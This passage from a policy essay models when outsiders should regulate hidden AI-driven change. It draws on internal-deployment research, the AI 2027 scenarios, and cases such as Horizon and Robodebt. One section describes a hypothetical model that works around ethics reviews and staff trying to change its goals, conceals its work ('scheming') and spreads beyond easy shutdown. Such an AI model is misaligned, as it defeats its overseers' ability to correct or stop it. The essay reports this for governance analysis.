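Waiting avoids the cost of acting in the 80% of cases where the change is harmless, which saves 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. But it also lets some harm become unpreventable. With a lag of two years, outsiders can no longer prevent half the harm, an expected loss of 0.2 × 50 = 10, so waiting is worse than acting now by 2. The two options are equal when leverage has fallen to 0.6, which takes about a year and a half, and any longer lag favours acting now. After about 6.6 years leverage is below 0.1, and even if outsiders then learn that the change is harmful, acting would cost more than the harm it could prevent.

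Suppose a reporting duty cuts the lag from two years to six months. Waiting then yields 14.8 instead of 8, which is better than acting now. Outsiders who wait six months can still prevent 84% of the harm, and in four cases out of five they never have to impose a restriction. In this example, earlier information is worth more than early restriction, provided that the burden of the reporting duty is less than 4.8.

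That result depends on the report showing whether the change is harmful. A regulator could learn from a permission list that an AI system settles small claims alone, but not how many valid claims it refuses. Outsiders must also be ready to respond. If any new rule takes a year to write, acting now yields only 4.1, because leverage falls during that year, and waiting for the six-month report yields 9.9. A regulator that already had the necessary powers when the report arrived would still get the full 14.8. *Radical Optionality* recommends this combination of better information and readiness to regulate, and Bullock (2026) argues that governments can build both without creating significant barriers to AI development.

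The answer also depends on the probability of harm, which outsiders can only guess. Acting now is better if that probability is above about 17% with a two-year lag, or above about 39% with a six-month lag. Two people who put the probability at 15% and 20%, but agree on everything else, would therefore disagree about whether to act now under the longer lag and agree to wait under the shorter one.

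Real leverage may not decline smoothly either. An insurer might be able to restore human review at any time until its last experienced handlers retire, but not after that. If leverage stayed at 1 for two years and then dropped to zero, waiting would yield 18 if the truth came out just before the drop and nothing if it came out just after. Outsiders would therefore want to know when the handlers will retire at least as much as they would want to know the system's error rate.

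### Option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974) and Henry (1974) independently developed an economic theory of why waiting can have value in decisions about the natural environment. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates it with a piece of land that someone can develop now, later or never. Development is irreversible, and nobody yet knows how much it will be worth.

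Suppose developing a piece of land will turn out to be worth either 60 more or 40 less than leaving it alone, with equal probability. The average gain is 10, so an owner who has to commit today should build. An owner who can wait until the value is known will build only in the good case, and can expect 0.5 × 60 = 30. The difference of 20 is the option value. In general, option value is the average value of the best choice made after learning the outcome, minus the average value of the best choice made beforehand. Fisher shows that it can never be negative, though the owner may have to give up some income while waiting.

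The theory originally favoured caution about development. Applied to the insurer, it would imply that managers should postpone dismissing their handlers, because they can always do so later but may not be able to rehire them. *The Value of Waiting*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a US think tank, applies similar reasoning from finance to AI bills and reaches the opposite recommendation, that legislators should wait to see where problems arise before acting. This is consistent with the theory if rules are hard to undo. Companies can't recover what they have spent on compliance, and Carvão and colleagues warn that detailed rules for a new technology may fix early assumptions in law.

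There are two kinds of irreversibility, one favouring early action and the other favouring delay. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) models both. In its example, a policy to stop emissions of a pollutant costs $2 billion, none of it recoverable. The pollutant does $20 of damage per ton each year, but in ten years this figure will become either $10 or $30, with equal probability. In an ordinary cost-benefit calculation, the policy's benefits exceed its cost by $500 million, which favours adopting it now. But waiting ten years and adopting the policy only if the damage is high is worth $87 million more.

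This conclusion depends on the numbers Pindyck assumes. His pollutant disappears from the environment at 2% a year. If the rate is 1%, so that the damage lasts longer, adopting the policy now is better by $162 million. If he then widens the uncertainty, so that damage will be either $0 or $40 per ton, waiting is better again. A worse bad case doesn't make early action more attractive here, because the average damage is unchanged and society would adopt the policy in the bad case anyway. The value of waiting depends on how much society would regret having paid for the policy in the good case.

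Outsiders who face AI-driven change don't know the equivalent of the decay rate, but they have some control over how reversible a rule is. If, in the timing model, they can repeal a rule once the change proves harmless and recover half its cost, acting now yields 14 instead of 10, and waiting is better only if the truth comes out within about eight months. An expiry date or a regular review would make repeal more likely. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) goes further and proposes that regulators treat learning and adjustment as a continuous part of their work. But a rule that stops a practice altogether also stops the experience that would show whether it was harmless, so the evidence for repeal might never arrive. A limited rule that leaves some firms free to continue avoids this problem.

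The argument for waiting has a similar weakness because, as Fisher explains, the option to postpone has value only because the decision-maker expects to learn something in the meantime. A regulator worried about an acid lake can measure its acidity every year, but one that cannot see into claims departments may know no more after three years than it did at the start. In the timing model, waiting yields nothing if the truth never comes out, while acting now still yields 10. People who want to delay rules on AI therefore have a reason to support measures that make change inside organisations easier to see.

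### When a crisis restores leverage

The argument so far describes only falling leverage. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects to this kind of account and criticises *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, for including only feedback that makes the problem worse. He argues that people also notice what is happening to them, organise and fight back, and he finds it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would coordinate to stop the process, but they argue that economic pressure would also weaken the politics and culture through which people might resist. Jedlička's case is conceptual and uses history mainly for illustration, but crises have often led to regulation. Carvão and colleagues count recurring economic crises among the origins of modern US regulation,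 and Eguiluz and colleagues cite the stricter drug-testing law that followed the thalidomide disaster.

Leverage depends on how much of the harm is still to come and how much of that outsiders can stop. A crisis can't undo past harm, but it may greatly increase outsiders' power to prevent the rest. Suppose that after two years 10 of the 100 units of harm have occurred, and lobbying means outsiders can prevent only 50 of the remaining 90. A scandal then weakens the industry's influence, so that they can prevent 80. Leverage rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the gain from waiting rises from 8 to 0.2 × (80 − 10) = 14, which is more than the gain from acting now. With these values of p, H and C, waiting is better whenever leverage after the crisis is above 0.6, however long the lag was.

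Early action may also prevent less harm than it does in the model. Legislators are often unwilling to pass a strict rule before anyone has been hurt. If today they would accept only a rule that prevents half the harm at the same cost, acting now yields 0.2 × 50 − 10 = 0. Outsiders would then do better to wait, even without a crisis, as long as the truth became known before they had lost nearly all their leverage.

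How much a crisis helps outsiders depends on what reduced their leverage. Publicity is effective against lobbying because it gives millions of scattered customers a reason to care about the same thing at once. But it doesn't retrain claims handlers or end garages' reliance on instant payment. A crisis may also produce a poor rule. Carvão and colleagues cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argued that vivid events can lead regulators to overreact to some risks and neglect others.

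Above all, a crisis may not happen. Suppose again that the lag is two years and a crisis would raise leverage to 0.8. If outsiders would learn the truth with or without a crisis, waiting is better than acting now when the chance of a crisis is above one in three. If they would learn it only through a crisis, the chance has to be above about 71%. Much of the harm from delegated decisions could be too scattered to cause a crisis. A thousand customers who each lose a few hundred pounds to a wrongly refused claim may never find out about each other, and each may assume that the insurer was right.

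## Scenarios of change inside an AI developer that the public does not see

The timing model depends on a lag and on how fast leverage falls. Nobody has measured either for an AI developer that automates most of its own research, so several writers have described how such a change might happen. A scenario can show that premises 1 to 3 could all hold while everyone acts on ordinary motives, but not that this is likely. For example, a six-step scenario in which each step has an 80% chance of following from the last has a 26% chance of coming true.

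Scenario writers also have different aims. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* offers scenarios chosen "not only for plausibility" but also to help officials test policies against a range of futures. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain, and it aims to predict correctly. The team calls it one of many possible futures and thinks the main events of 2027 could unfold up to five times faster or slower. In July 2025 they moved their median date for an AI that codes better than the best engineers a year and a half later.

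### Why the best models start work inside the company

In April 2025 Stix and colleagues predicted that AI developers would use their most advanced models internally before selling them, and might never sell some of them. Their reasons are mainly commercial. A developer's scarcest and most valuable labour is its own researchers. A model that could do their work might earn the developer more internally than as a product, because it could help to build a better model, which could help to build the next. Developers also have a competitive reason to hold a model back, since rivals could use it if it were sold.

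Stix and colleagues also expect a "winner takes all" market, an idea they take from the International AI Safety Report. According to that report, a model like GPT-4 cost an estimated $40 million to train but costs only a few cents per query to run, so a leading company can serve a huge market cheaply. On its own, this is a reason to sell a model as widely as possible. It is a reason to keep the model inside the company only if the developer expects to gain more from reaching human-level AI first than it loses in sales.

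Stix and colleagues found few dated cases. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before its release, and an Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, about six months before ChatGPT came out. Models could do little of a researcher's work at the time, so both cases are evidence about late release but not about delegation. Some of the delay may also benefit the public. OpenAI held back its speech model Voice Engine for over a year and used the prototype for safety research, which Stix and colleagues commend.

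A model may also have more freedom inside the company than outside it. Developers experiment with "helpful-only" models, which they don't offer to the public and which carry out harmful requests as readily as harmless ones. A model that helps with research may need permission to read the company's code, change it and run the result. Stix and colleagues had no public evidence of what permissions internal models held. They noted that best practice was for an engineer to review AI-written code, but warned that models might produce code too fast for engineers to review. Four months later, OpenAI's Codex team began the project in which agents took over almost all the reviewing.

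### Harm before release

Developers usually concentrate their safety tests just before releasing a model. In January 2025, METR argued that this approach suits products that mainly endanger their buyers, but that a powerful AI model can endanger other people as soon as it exists. Somebody could steal it, employees could misuse it, or it could pursue goals that nobody intended, perhaps even during training. A test just before release comes too late to prevent any of these. Even if a developer stops using a model, thieves can steal its weights (the numbers that training produces) for as long as the developer keeps them.

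METR therefore wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before many of their own staff use a model. Other industries already work this way. People who study dangerous pathogens must have strong security long before they have a product. Stix and colleagues report that an American manufacturer must satisfy the Environmental Protection Agency before it test-markets a new chemical. It must state the largest quantity it will make and how many people it will expose.

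If METR is right, some of the harm may come before release, and outsiders who wait for the release will have lost part of their leverage by then. METR argued that such harm could happen but gave no example of it. In 2026, however, agents that developers were testing broke into other organisations' systems.

### Two routes to a larger harm

Stix and colleagues describe two ways in which hidden automation could harm people far beyond the company. In one, the developer loses control of its AI. The developer tells an advanced model to improve its AI research, and the model cuts the cost of training to a third. The developer then gives it bigger projects and more computing power. But ethics reviews, legal checks and staff who want to change the model's goal slow the work down. Because the model gets results when it works around these obstacles, training reinforces the habit, and it learns to conceal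 what it is doing. Researchers call this "scheming". By the time anyone notices, copies of the model may be running in so much of the company that staff can't easily stop them. Stix and colleagues' evidence of scheming came from controlled tests, in which models schemed incompetently.

They add a rough calculation of how much automation could speed up research. Suppose developers' algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, so that after t years efficiency has grown by a factor of 3<sup>t</sup>. With AI researchers the yearly factor rises to 9. A normal year's progress then takes

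9<sup>t</sup> = 3, so t = 0.5 years.

Making a year's progress in six months doubles the rate of progress, though Stix and colleagues describe it as tripling. At three times the speed, the yearly factor would be 27 and a year's progress would take four months.

Either way, when progress is faster, more of it happens before the public finds out. Suppose the public learns about a model six months after the staff start using it. By then, efficiency has improved by a factor of about 1.7 at the normal pace and 3 at the faster pace. The faster pace is an assumption, chosen to give a sense of scale. At that pace, the developer also has less time to check each model before a better one replaces it.

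In the other route, which doesn't require the AI to disobey anyone, an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the company's next model and gradually begin to use it for their own ends. The model can do work that would otherwise need many employees, so few people have to know. If the gains come from better software alone, the company doesn't need new buildings or more chips, and the acceleration "may not produce any externally visible warning shots". In the extreme case, the group could attempt the kind of coup that Davidson and colleagues describe. Both routes depend on AI that can do most of a developer's research, which Stix and colleagues said was not yet feasible when they wrote.

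### How the public finds out in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain builds a series of models, each of which helps develop the next. The scenario expresses the effect as a multiple of the speed at which algorithms would improve without AI help.

| Model | Staff have it | Public learns of it | Speed-up by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | Early 2026, when OpenBrain releases it | 1.5 times |
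| Agent-3, a superhuman coder | March 2027 | July 2027, when OpenBrain releases a smaller version | 10 times |
| Agent-4, a superhuman researcher | September 2027 | October 2027, through a leak | 50 times |

In the scenario AI 2027, the public learns about the AI system Agent-3 about four months after it is developed, and about its successor, Agent-4, after about one month. Outsiders still end up further behind with Agent-4 because research is moving faster by then. During the four months, research runs at between 4 and 10 times its normal speed, so outsiders miss the equivalent of 16 to 40 months of ordinary progress on algorithms. During the one month, it runs at 50 times its normal speed, so they miss the equivalent of about four years. AI 2027 predicts that such gains will run into limits, but if research speeds up this much, outsiders could learn of each change sooner than before and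 still have less time to respond.

The lag also differs greatly between outsiders. In January 2027, Chinese spies and a few dozen American officials know about Agent-2, the model before Agent-3, and China steals its weights in February. The British government's AI Security Institute, which evaluates models, has an agreement to see new ones before "deployment", but OpenBrain takes the word to mean deployment outside the company, so the institute hears nothing. Outside evaluators get the smaller version of Agent-3 a week before its release.

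In July, rival companies realise they can't catch up and ask for immediate regulation, but OpenBrain already has the president's support. A leak in October has more effect, when a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* a memo in which OpenBrain's researchers warn that Agent-4 may be working against them. Congress issues subpoenas, and the government sets up a committee with OpenBrain's leaders to oversee the company.

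The committee then has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4. AI 2027 has one ending in which OpenBrain slows down and another in which it races on. So even in this scenario, the public finds out while there is still time to change course. But the committee, not the public, makes the decision, and it has to do so in a hurry, with a Chinese rival two months behind.

### Who should be told

In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argues against secrecy. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI at least as good as the best people at every kind of mental work. Kokotajlo guesses that developers typically announce a new capability three to nine months after they first have it. He predicts that they will try to keep AGI secret for longer because they will fear a public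 backlash, faster competition and an order to stop. A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the AI was trustworthy, with too little outside expertise to catch their mistakes.

Kokotajlo expects the developer to tell the White House, partly for its own protection. A president who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one already involved might treat the whistleblower as a traitor. Telling the White House could therefore make it harder for other outsiders to find out.

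This is a difficulty for the oversight framework that Stix and colleagues propose. Many developers have safety policies that name dangerous capabilities and the precautions each one triggers, and Stix and colleagues want these policies to cover internal use as well. Before staff could use a new model, an internal team would test it, above all for scheming, and report to a board. The board would decide whether the company could use the model, who could use it and for what. The company might also limit how much critical code the model could write on its own. Much of this would go into an "internal usage policy", which seems similar to the permission list that Chan and colleagues suggest.

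Staff who use the model would see the usage policy and a description of the model's capabilities. If national security was at stake, a government agency would see both, plus the safety test results. In return, governments could offer help with energy supply and security. The public would learn little beyond an outline of the safeguards, partly because Stix and colleagues fear that more detail would speed up the race between companies. Their framework could nearly eliminate the delay for one agency, but journalists, customers and most investors would still have no way to use their influence. Companies would also set up the framework themselves. Stix and colleagues prefer a board of outside experts, but the company would appoint its members, and Stix and colleagues concede that the board might be unable to stop a company that overrules or disbands it.

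Kokotajlo used to share the worry that publishing would speed up a race, but he now thinks rivals will go as fast as they can whatever a developer publishes. He suggests that once a developer's models pass a set score, it should publish the best results of its internal models. It should also give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model its staff use, and publish its safety argument for comment. Hostile groups would learn some things sooner, but he expects China's government to know most of them anyway. If he is wrong about either the race or China, the case for telling only an agency becomes much stronger. He says he is less sure of his recommendations than of the danger.

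### Could a developer keep the secret?

One objection is that developers need customers to help pay for chips and electricity and to satisfy investors. Even OpenBrain has revenue of $35 billion in 2026, against computing costs of $40 billion. But a developer can earn money from a smaller or older model while its staff use the best one. Brinton's comparison showed that in 2026 the models available to Anthropic's staff were ahead of the public ones, which fits this compromise. It supports the prediction that developers will use their best models internally first, but not the stronger prediction that they will stop selling advanced models altogether. Kokotajlo accepts that secrecy could fail if an AI had to learn from millions of conversations with customers.

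Rivals may also force a company to release a model. OpenBrain's competitors start three to nine months behind it, and it releases the smaller Agent-3 only when they approach the level it had reached six months earlier. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026), a later scenario in which two competitors are only a month behind, acknowledges that several real companies were close to the lead by the start of 2026. OpenBrain could not have waited so long against rivals that close. However, a company with a one-month lead has more to lose if its product helps the others. The events of 2026 count against the assumption of a single dominant developer, but they don't settle whether close competition leads to more openness.

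Foreign intelligence services will probably learn what an AI developer is keeping secret, but they have little reason to tell American voters. *AI 2027* and Kokotajlo both assume that China will find out, and Kokotajlo points out that the Manhattan Project kept the atomic bomb secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

Outsiders can see an AI developer's computing sites more easily than what runs on them. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the fictional developer OpenBrain uses 6% of its computing power in June 2027 to run 250,000 copies of its Agent-3 model and 25% for experiments, and neither share would be visible from outside. How much outsiders can learn from the sites depends on whether progress needs more hardware. Stix and colleagues consider rapid gains from software alone, which would not be visible at the sites. In *AI 2027*, a shortage of computing power for experiments holds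 research back, but research still reaches 50 times its normal speed.

In the scenarios, employees are the most likely source of leaks. Mills's Axios report on unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI drew on more than two dozen sources, while a single source reveals OpenBrain's secret. This supports the prediction that the public will hear about some models from worried staff. It also suggests that real developers in 2026 were less secretive than OpenBrain, although a developer with far more capable AI might need fewer people who could leak information.

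Developers also volunteered more information in 2026 than these stories would suggest. OpenAI described how its Codex team worked, and Anthropic published figures on how much of its own work AI was doing and gave six METR evaluators continuing access. At least for the AI of 2026, this contradicts the assumption that a developer will hide that AI is speeding up its research. Kokotajlo's prediction is about AGI, so openness before that point doesn't refute it. Companies that publish this information by choice can also stop publishing it.

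The scenarios also assume that outsiders miss the change because they don't know about the model. In the Codex case, outsiders knew about the model but not what it was approving, and they would not have learned this from the published scores and access for researchers that Kokotajlo proposes.

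## Historical cases in which outsiders learned late

For real events, inquiries and historians can often establish from documents when the change or harm began, when insiders knew about it, when the public found out, and when outsiders acted. In a scenario, the writer decides when the public finds out. The six cases here all predate modern AI, and they show what delayed outsiders and how much outsiders could still prevent once they acted.

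### Horizon

Around September 1999, the state-owned British Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. Independent subpostmasters ran most of these branches, and their contract made them responsible for any shortfall. Horizon sometimes showed a shortfall when no money was missing. Some staff at its supplier, Fujitsu, had discovered this before the installation began, according to the first report of the public Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025). The Post Office nevertheless used Horizon's figures to prosecute people in England and Wales for theft, fraud and false accounting from 2000 until the autumn of 2013. Prosecutors in Scotland and Northern Ireland continued for some years after that.

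Horizon was ordinary software, and the Post Office's own investigators and lawyers chose whom to prosecute. But they treated Horizon's figures as proof that money was missing, which is much like approving an AI system's output without understanding it.

Outsiders could have learned of Horizon's errors early, because subpostmasters complained almost as soon as they had the system. *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Bill* (Evennett, 2024) dates the first reports of errors to 2000. But each complainant seemed to be the only one. According to Computer Weekly's *Post Office dishonesty in Horizon scandal is reason enough*, every subpostmaster the magazine had interviewed said that the Post Office, when asked for help, told them nobody else was having trouble. Computer Weekly also reported from the inquiry's hearings that when an IT expert found problems at a branch in Lancashire, the Post Office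 paid £180,000 to keep them out of public view.

The courts didn't uncover the fault either. From 2000, criminal courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer had worked properly unless there was evidence that it hadn't. Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of that evidence. *Computer says 'guilty'* (Green, 2021) quotes Paul Marshall, a barrister in the later appeals, as saying that in almost all cases a Horizon shortfall was the only evidence against the defendant. Lawyers and judges routinely took the printout to be true, so when a defendant said the system was wrong, the court treated outsiders' first sign of the fault as an excuse.

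Alan Bates, a former subpostmaster, contacted Computer Weekly in 2004, according to PBS's *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, but the magazine did not publish its first article on the matter until May 2009. In that article the Post Office denied receiving any complaints. Readers who had complained realised that others had too, and within months Bates had set up a campaign group. Members of Parliament took up the cause, and in 2012 the Post Office agreed to pay for an independent investigation by the accountancy firm Second Sight.

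Second Sight's interim report of July 2013 was open to different readings. Evennett describes it as highlighting faults in Horizon, while the Post Office's *Chronology of Key Events and Projects* records that the report found no evidence of system-wide problems at that stage. A week later the barrister Simon Clarke warned the Post Office in writing that its main expert witness had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of. The Post Office stopped its prosecutions that autumn, but lawyers for those already convicted did not see Clarke's warning until 2020.

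Only a court case settled whether Horizon was reliable. In December 2019 the High Court ruled for 555 claimants, mostly subpostmasters, and found that the original system had contained bugs and errors. The claimants had settled with the Post Office a few days earlier for £42.5 million plus costs. By Evennett's figures, £31 million of that went to the company that funded the case, which left about £20,700 per claimant. Few people could have brought such a case without a funder and several hundred other claimants.

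By then outsiders had no leverage left over the Post Office's prosecutions. If the Post Office had spread them evenly from 2000 to autumn 2013, about a third would still have been to come when Computer Weekly published its story in 2009, so leverage at that point would have been roughly 0.3. Outsiders could still overturn convictions and pay compensation, but they did so slowly until a television drama appeared in January 2024. By the end of February, courts had overturned 103 of an estimated 983 convictions, and Parliament then quashed most of the others by statute. Lloyd reports in *Post Office scandal* that the campaign "accelerated dramatically" after the drama, though the High Court's findings had been public for four years.

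The government had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 claimants by 30 September 2026, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. The inquiry found "a real possibility" that 13 suicides were linked to Horizon, as The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* reports.

It is still partly unclear when insiders knew. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry concluded that a number of Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original system could produce errors. The inquiry left the detailed evidence for a later volume. Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reports that by May 2026 the police had questioned 13 of 53 people of interest and hoped to send files to prosecutors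 by early 2028.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is closer to full delegation, because it removed a check that officials used to make. From 2015 the government used software to compare the earnings reported by people on benefits with their tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a yearly total, so the software divided that total by 26.

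Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then spent six months on benefits with no other income. The software would average her earnings to A$1,000 for every fortnight of the year, including those in which she earned nothing, and calculate that the government had overpaid her. Previously, an official would have investigated such a mismatch, for example by asking the employer for pay records. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week.

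A royal commission found in July 2023 that government lawyers had advised in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way did not fit the law. Outsiders could have known that something was wrong by January 2017, when recipients were comparing their letters on social media and newspapers were reporting obvious mistakes. Ministers defended the scheme. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, examined it in early 2017 and recommended improvements without ruling on whether it was legal. The royal commission later found that officials had misled the Ombudsman.

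Starting in March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that an average did not prove a debt. The tribunal didn't publish rulings at that level. An appeal would have moved the argument to a more public forum, but the government didn't file one. The government conceded the point only in November 2019, in a Federal Court case over one woman's debt. By then it had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$750 million of it.

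The government agreed to pay the money back, so outsiders could still undo most of the financial loss. They could do much less about the fear and distress of people who had spent months disputing a debt they didn't owe.

Robodebt lasted about three years after the public outcry, while Horizon's victims waited two decades for a judgment. One likely reason for the difference is that Robodebt affected hundreds of thousands of people within a short time, and they found each other online within weeks. Another is that anyone with payslips could check Robodebt's arithmetic, whereas a subpostmaster needed Fujitsu's records to show that Horizon had caused a false shortfall.

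### Tobacco and fossil fuels

Tobacco and oil companies studied the dangers of their own products and told the public something different. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses these histories to argue for transparency and independent checks. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) uses them to warn against demanding too much evidence before governments act.

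Tobacco companies' internal documents show that their own research confirmed that smoking was harmful. In 1954 manufacturers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. One executive explained, "Doubt is our product". But outsiders already had good evidence. Large studies in Britain and the United States had linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950, and in 1954 the American Cancer Society found that smokers had a 52% higher death rate. The US Surgeon General, the government's chief public health spokesman, formally accepted the link in 1964.

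The first American rule, in 1966, required one line on each cigarette packet warning that smoking might be hazardous. Tobacco companies had lobbied for that line instead of a stronger warning, and they opposed a South Dakota bill that would have required a skull and crossbones. The federal rule also overrode stricter state efforts. In 1998 the largest companies settled lawsuits with US states and territories, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

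Secrecy explains less of this delay than the internal documents might suggest, because the main facts had been in medical journals for 16 years before the first warning label. Publishing the companies' research would mainly have stopped them from claiming that scientists were still undecided. To support their argument, Casper and colleagues quote S. J. Green, who ran research at British American Tobacco and later broke with the company. He called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

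Tobacco is unusual in having medical data that show how leverage falls over a smoker's life. Richard Doll and colleagues followed British doctors for fifty years and reported in 2004 that lifelong smokers died about ten years early. Those who stopped at 30 regained about ten years, while stopping at 40 regained nine, at 50 six and at 60 three. A smoker aged 30 when the 1950 studies came out was 46 when the warning label appeared in 1966. By then quitting could save about seven of the ten years, so leverage over that person's lost years had fallen from nearly 1 to about 0.7, though it was still 1 for someone who had not yet started smoking.

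The record on fossil fuels is similar, though the harm accumulates differently. In 1968 the Stanford Research Institute told the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade body, that carbon dioxide was likely to warm the planet and could melt ice caps. Exxon's researchers later modelled future warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83%, according to Bommasani and colleagues. An engineer warned the petroleum institute's task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Six months later, in 1980, the institute published a booklet that played down the risk.

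Outsiders had the basic science here too. President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers warned him about carbon dioxide in 1965, three years before the petroleum institute received its report. Bommasani and colleagues note that the companies' findings agreed with academic ones. Most governments first committed to a response in the 1992 United Nations climate convention, which contained no binding emissions cuts.

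More than half of all the carbon dioxide that people have released by burning fossil fuels has entered the atmosphere since 1990. Governments in 1992 could therefore still have prevented a large share of the emissions to date, but they prevented little of it. It was too late to avoid earlier emissions, much of which will stay in the air for centuries. Cutting emissions only prevents further additions to the total, whereas quitting smoking lets the body partly recover.

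### The Manhattan Project

Some outsiders can learn of a secret project much earlier than others, as happened with the American atomic bomb. Soviet intelligence learned of British plans for a bomb in the autumn of 1941, before the US Army took charge of the American project in 1942. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked first on the British project and then at the American laboratory in Los Alamos, passed technical details to Soviet intelligence for years.

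In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He concluded, without help from spies, that the work had become secret, and he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. He could infer the secrecy because he knew what physicists would normally have published. The buyer in Grossman's model reasons in the same way, assuming the worst of a seller who says nothing.

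Members of Congress voted money for the Manhattan Project without knowing its purpose. Harry Truman, then a senator who led a committee on waste in military spending, began asking questions in 1943 and stopped when the Secretary of War asked him to. A handful of congressional leaders learned about the bomb in 1944. Truman got a full account in April 1945, after he had become president, and the public found out when the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

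At its peak the project employed roughly 125,000 people, but very few of them knew what they were making. The earlier calculation, in which each extra witness raises the chance of exposure, should therefore count only people who understand what they see. An organisation that divides its work finely enough can have a large staff but few such witnesses.

Most of Congress had no say in whether to build or use the first bombs. Congress still had considerable influence over what came next, and in 1946 it passed a law that moved atomic energy from military to civilian control. The comparison with a company is limited because the project had wartime censorship and state power behind it, and many legislators might have approved had they known.

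### Recombinant DNA

In the 1970s molecular biologists warned about the dangers of their own work before it had hurt anybody. In 1973 researchers first joined pieces of DNA from different sources and copied them in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that bacteria carrying, for example, genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory. Scientists at a conference that summer decided to publish a letter about the danger, which appeared in the journal *Science* in September. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to suspend certain experiments.

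About 150 people, including journalists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that increased with the risk. The precautions for riskier experiments included sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, required similar precautions in the work it funded.

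Later evidence was mostly reassuring. Tests suggested that the usual laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* was very unlikely to spread or cause disease, and laboratories gained experience without an accident that hurt the public. The NIH relaxed its rules substantially in 1978 and several more times over the next few years.

The rules hindered research while they lasted. In 1978 a Harvard team that hoped to make human insulin in bacteria took its experiment to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down in England, because the American rules required a level of containment it couldn't get at home. But the NIH could loosen the rules step by step without a new law, and the permitted experiments produced the evidence for doing so. In the timing model's terms, outsiders acted early, recovered part of the loss and kept learning. Most of the original precautions were probably unnecessary,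 since biologists went on to do far more of this work under looser rules without the feared outbreak, though nobody can rule out that the first rules prevented some harm.

This history counts against premise 2 as a general claim, since insiders told the public within months. But they had unusual reasons to speak. The scientists and their assistants would have been the first to fall ill, few of them yet had a commercial stake in the technique, and one public agency paid for much of the research. Private companies weren't bound by the NIH rules, although many said they would follow them. By contrast, a frontier AI developer has investors and rivals, and no single funder could pause the whole field.

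### Comparing the dates

| Case | Change or harm began | Insiders knew | Outsiders could have known | Outsiders acted | Leverage left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 1999 | 1999 | 2000 (complaints), 2009 (press) | 2019 | None over the Post Office's prosecutions, some over redress |
| Robodebt | 2015 | Late 2014 | January 2017 | November 2019 | High for money, low for distress |
| Tobacco | Before 1950 | 1950s | 1950 | 1966 | Full for people who had not started |
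| Fossil fuels | 19th century | 1968 | 1965 | 1992 | High for later emissions |
| Manhattan Project | 1942 | 1942 | 1941 (Soviet intelligence), 1944 (a few legislators), 1945 (public) | 1946 | None over the first bombs, high over later control |
| Recombinant DNA | 1973 | 1973 | 1973 | 1974–1976 | Nearly full |

Some of these dates involve judgement, because "insiders" may mean a few engineers or a whole board, and hindsight makes it easier to say what outsiders could have known. A member of Parliament who received one subpostmaster's letter in 2001 had little reason to believe it over the Post Office's reply.

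Even so, the four premises don't quite capture the delay between the first signs of harm and their acceptance in the Horizon and Robodebt cases. Outsiders saw the first signs within a year or two, but a court case settled the matter only after another 19 years for Horizon and almost three for Robodebt. During that time, each institution denied the fault and held the records or legal advice that could have settled the argument. With tobacco and fossil fuels, too, governments acted long after independent scientists had published the main facts. Outsiders who wait for visible evidence of harm may therefore have to wait again for somebody with authority to accept it.

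This affects the timing model, which assumes that outsiders act as soon as the truth becomes visible. If a three-year dispute follows a two-year lag, they act after five years, and the gain from waiting falls from 8 to 1.5, while acting now still yields 10. A reporting duty would do less good than the model implied if the company could keep disputing what its reports meant, and more if the regulator could inspect the records behind them.

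Horizon and Robodebt had victims who knew that something was wrong. A subpostmaster who hadn't stolen anything knew that the shortfall Horizon reported was false. When an AI system takes over a decision inside a company and gets it wrong, there may be nobody affected who knows. An insurer's customers, for example, may assume that a wrongly refused claim was refused correctly. Even the first signs could then take much longer to appear than they did for Horizon.

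### The cases history leaves out

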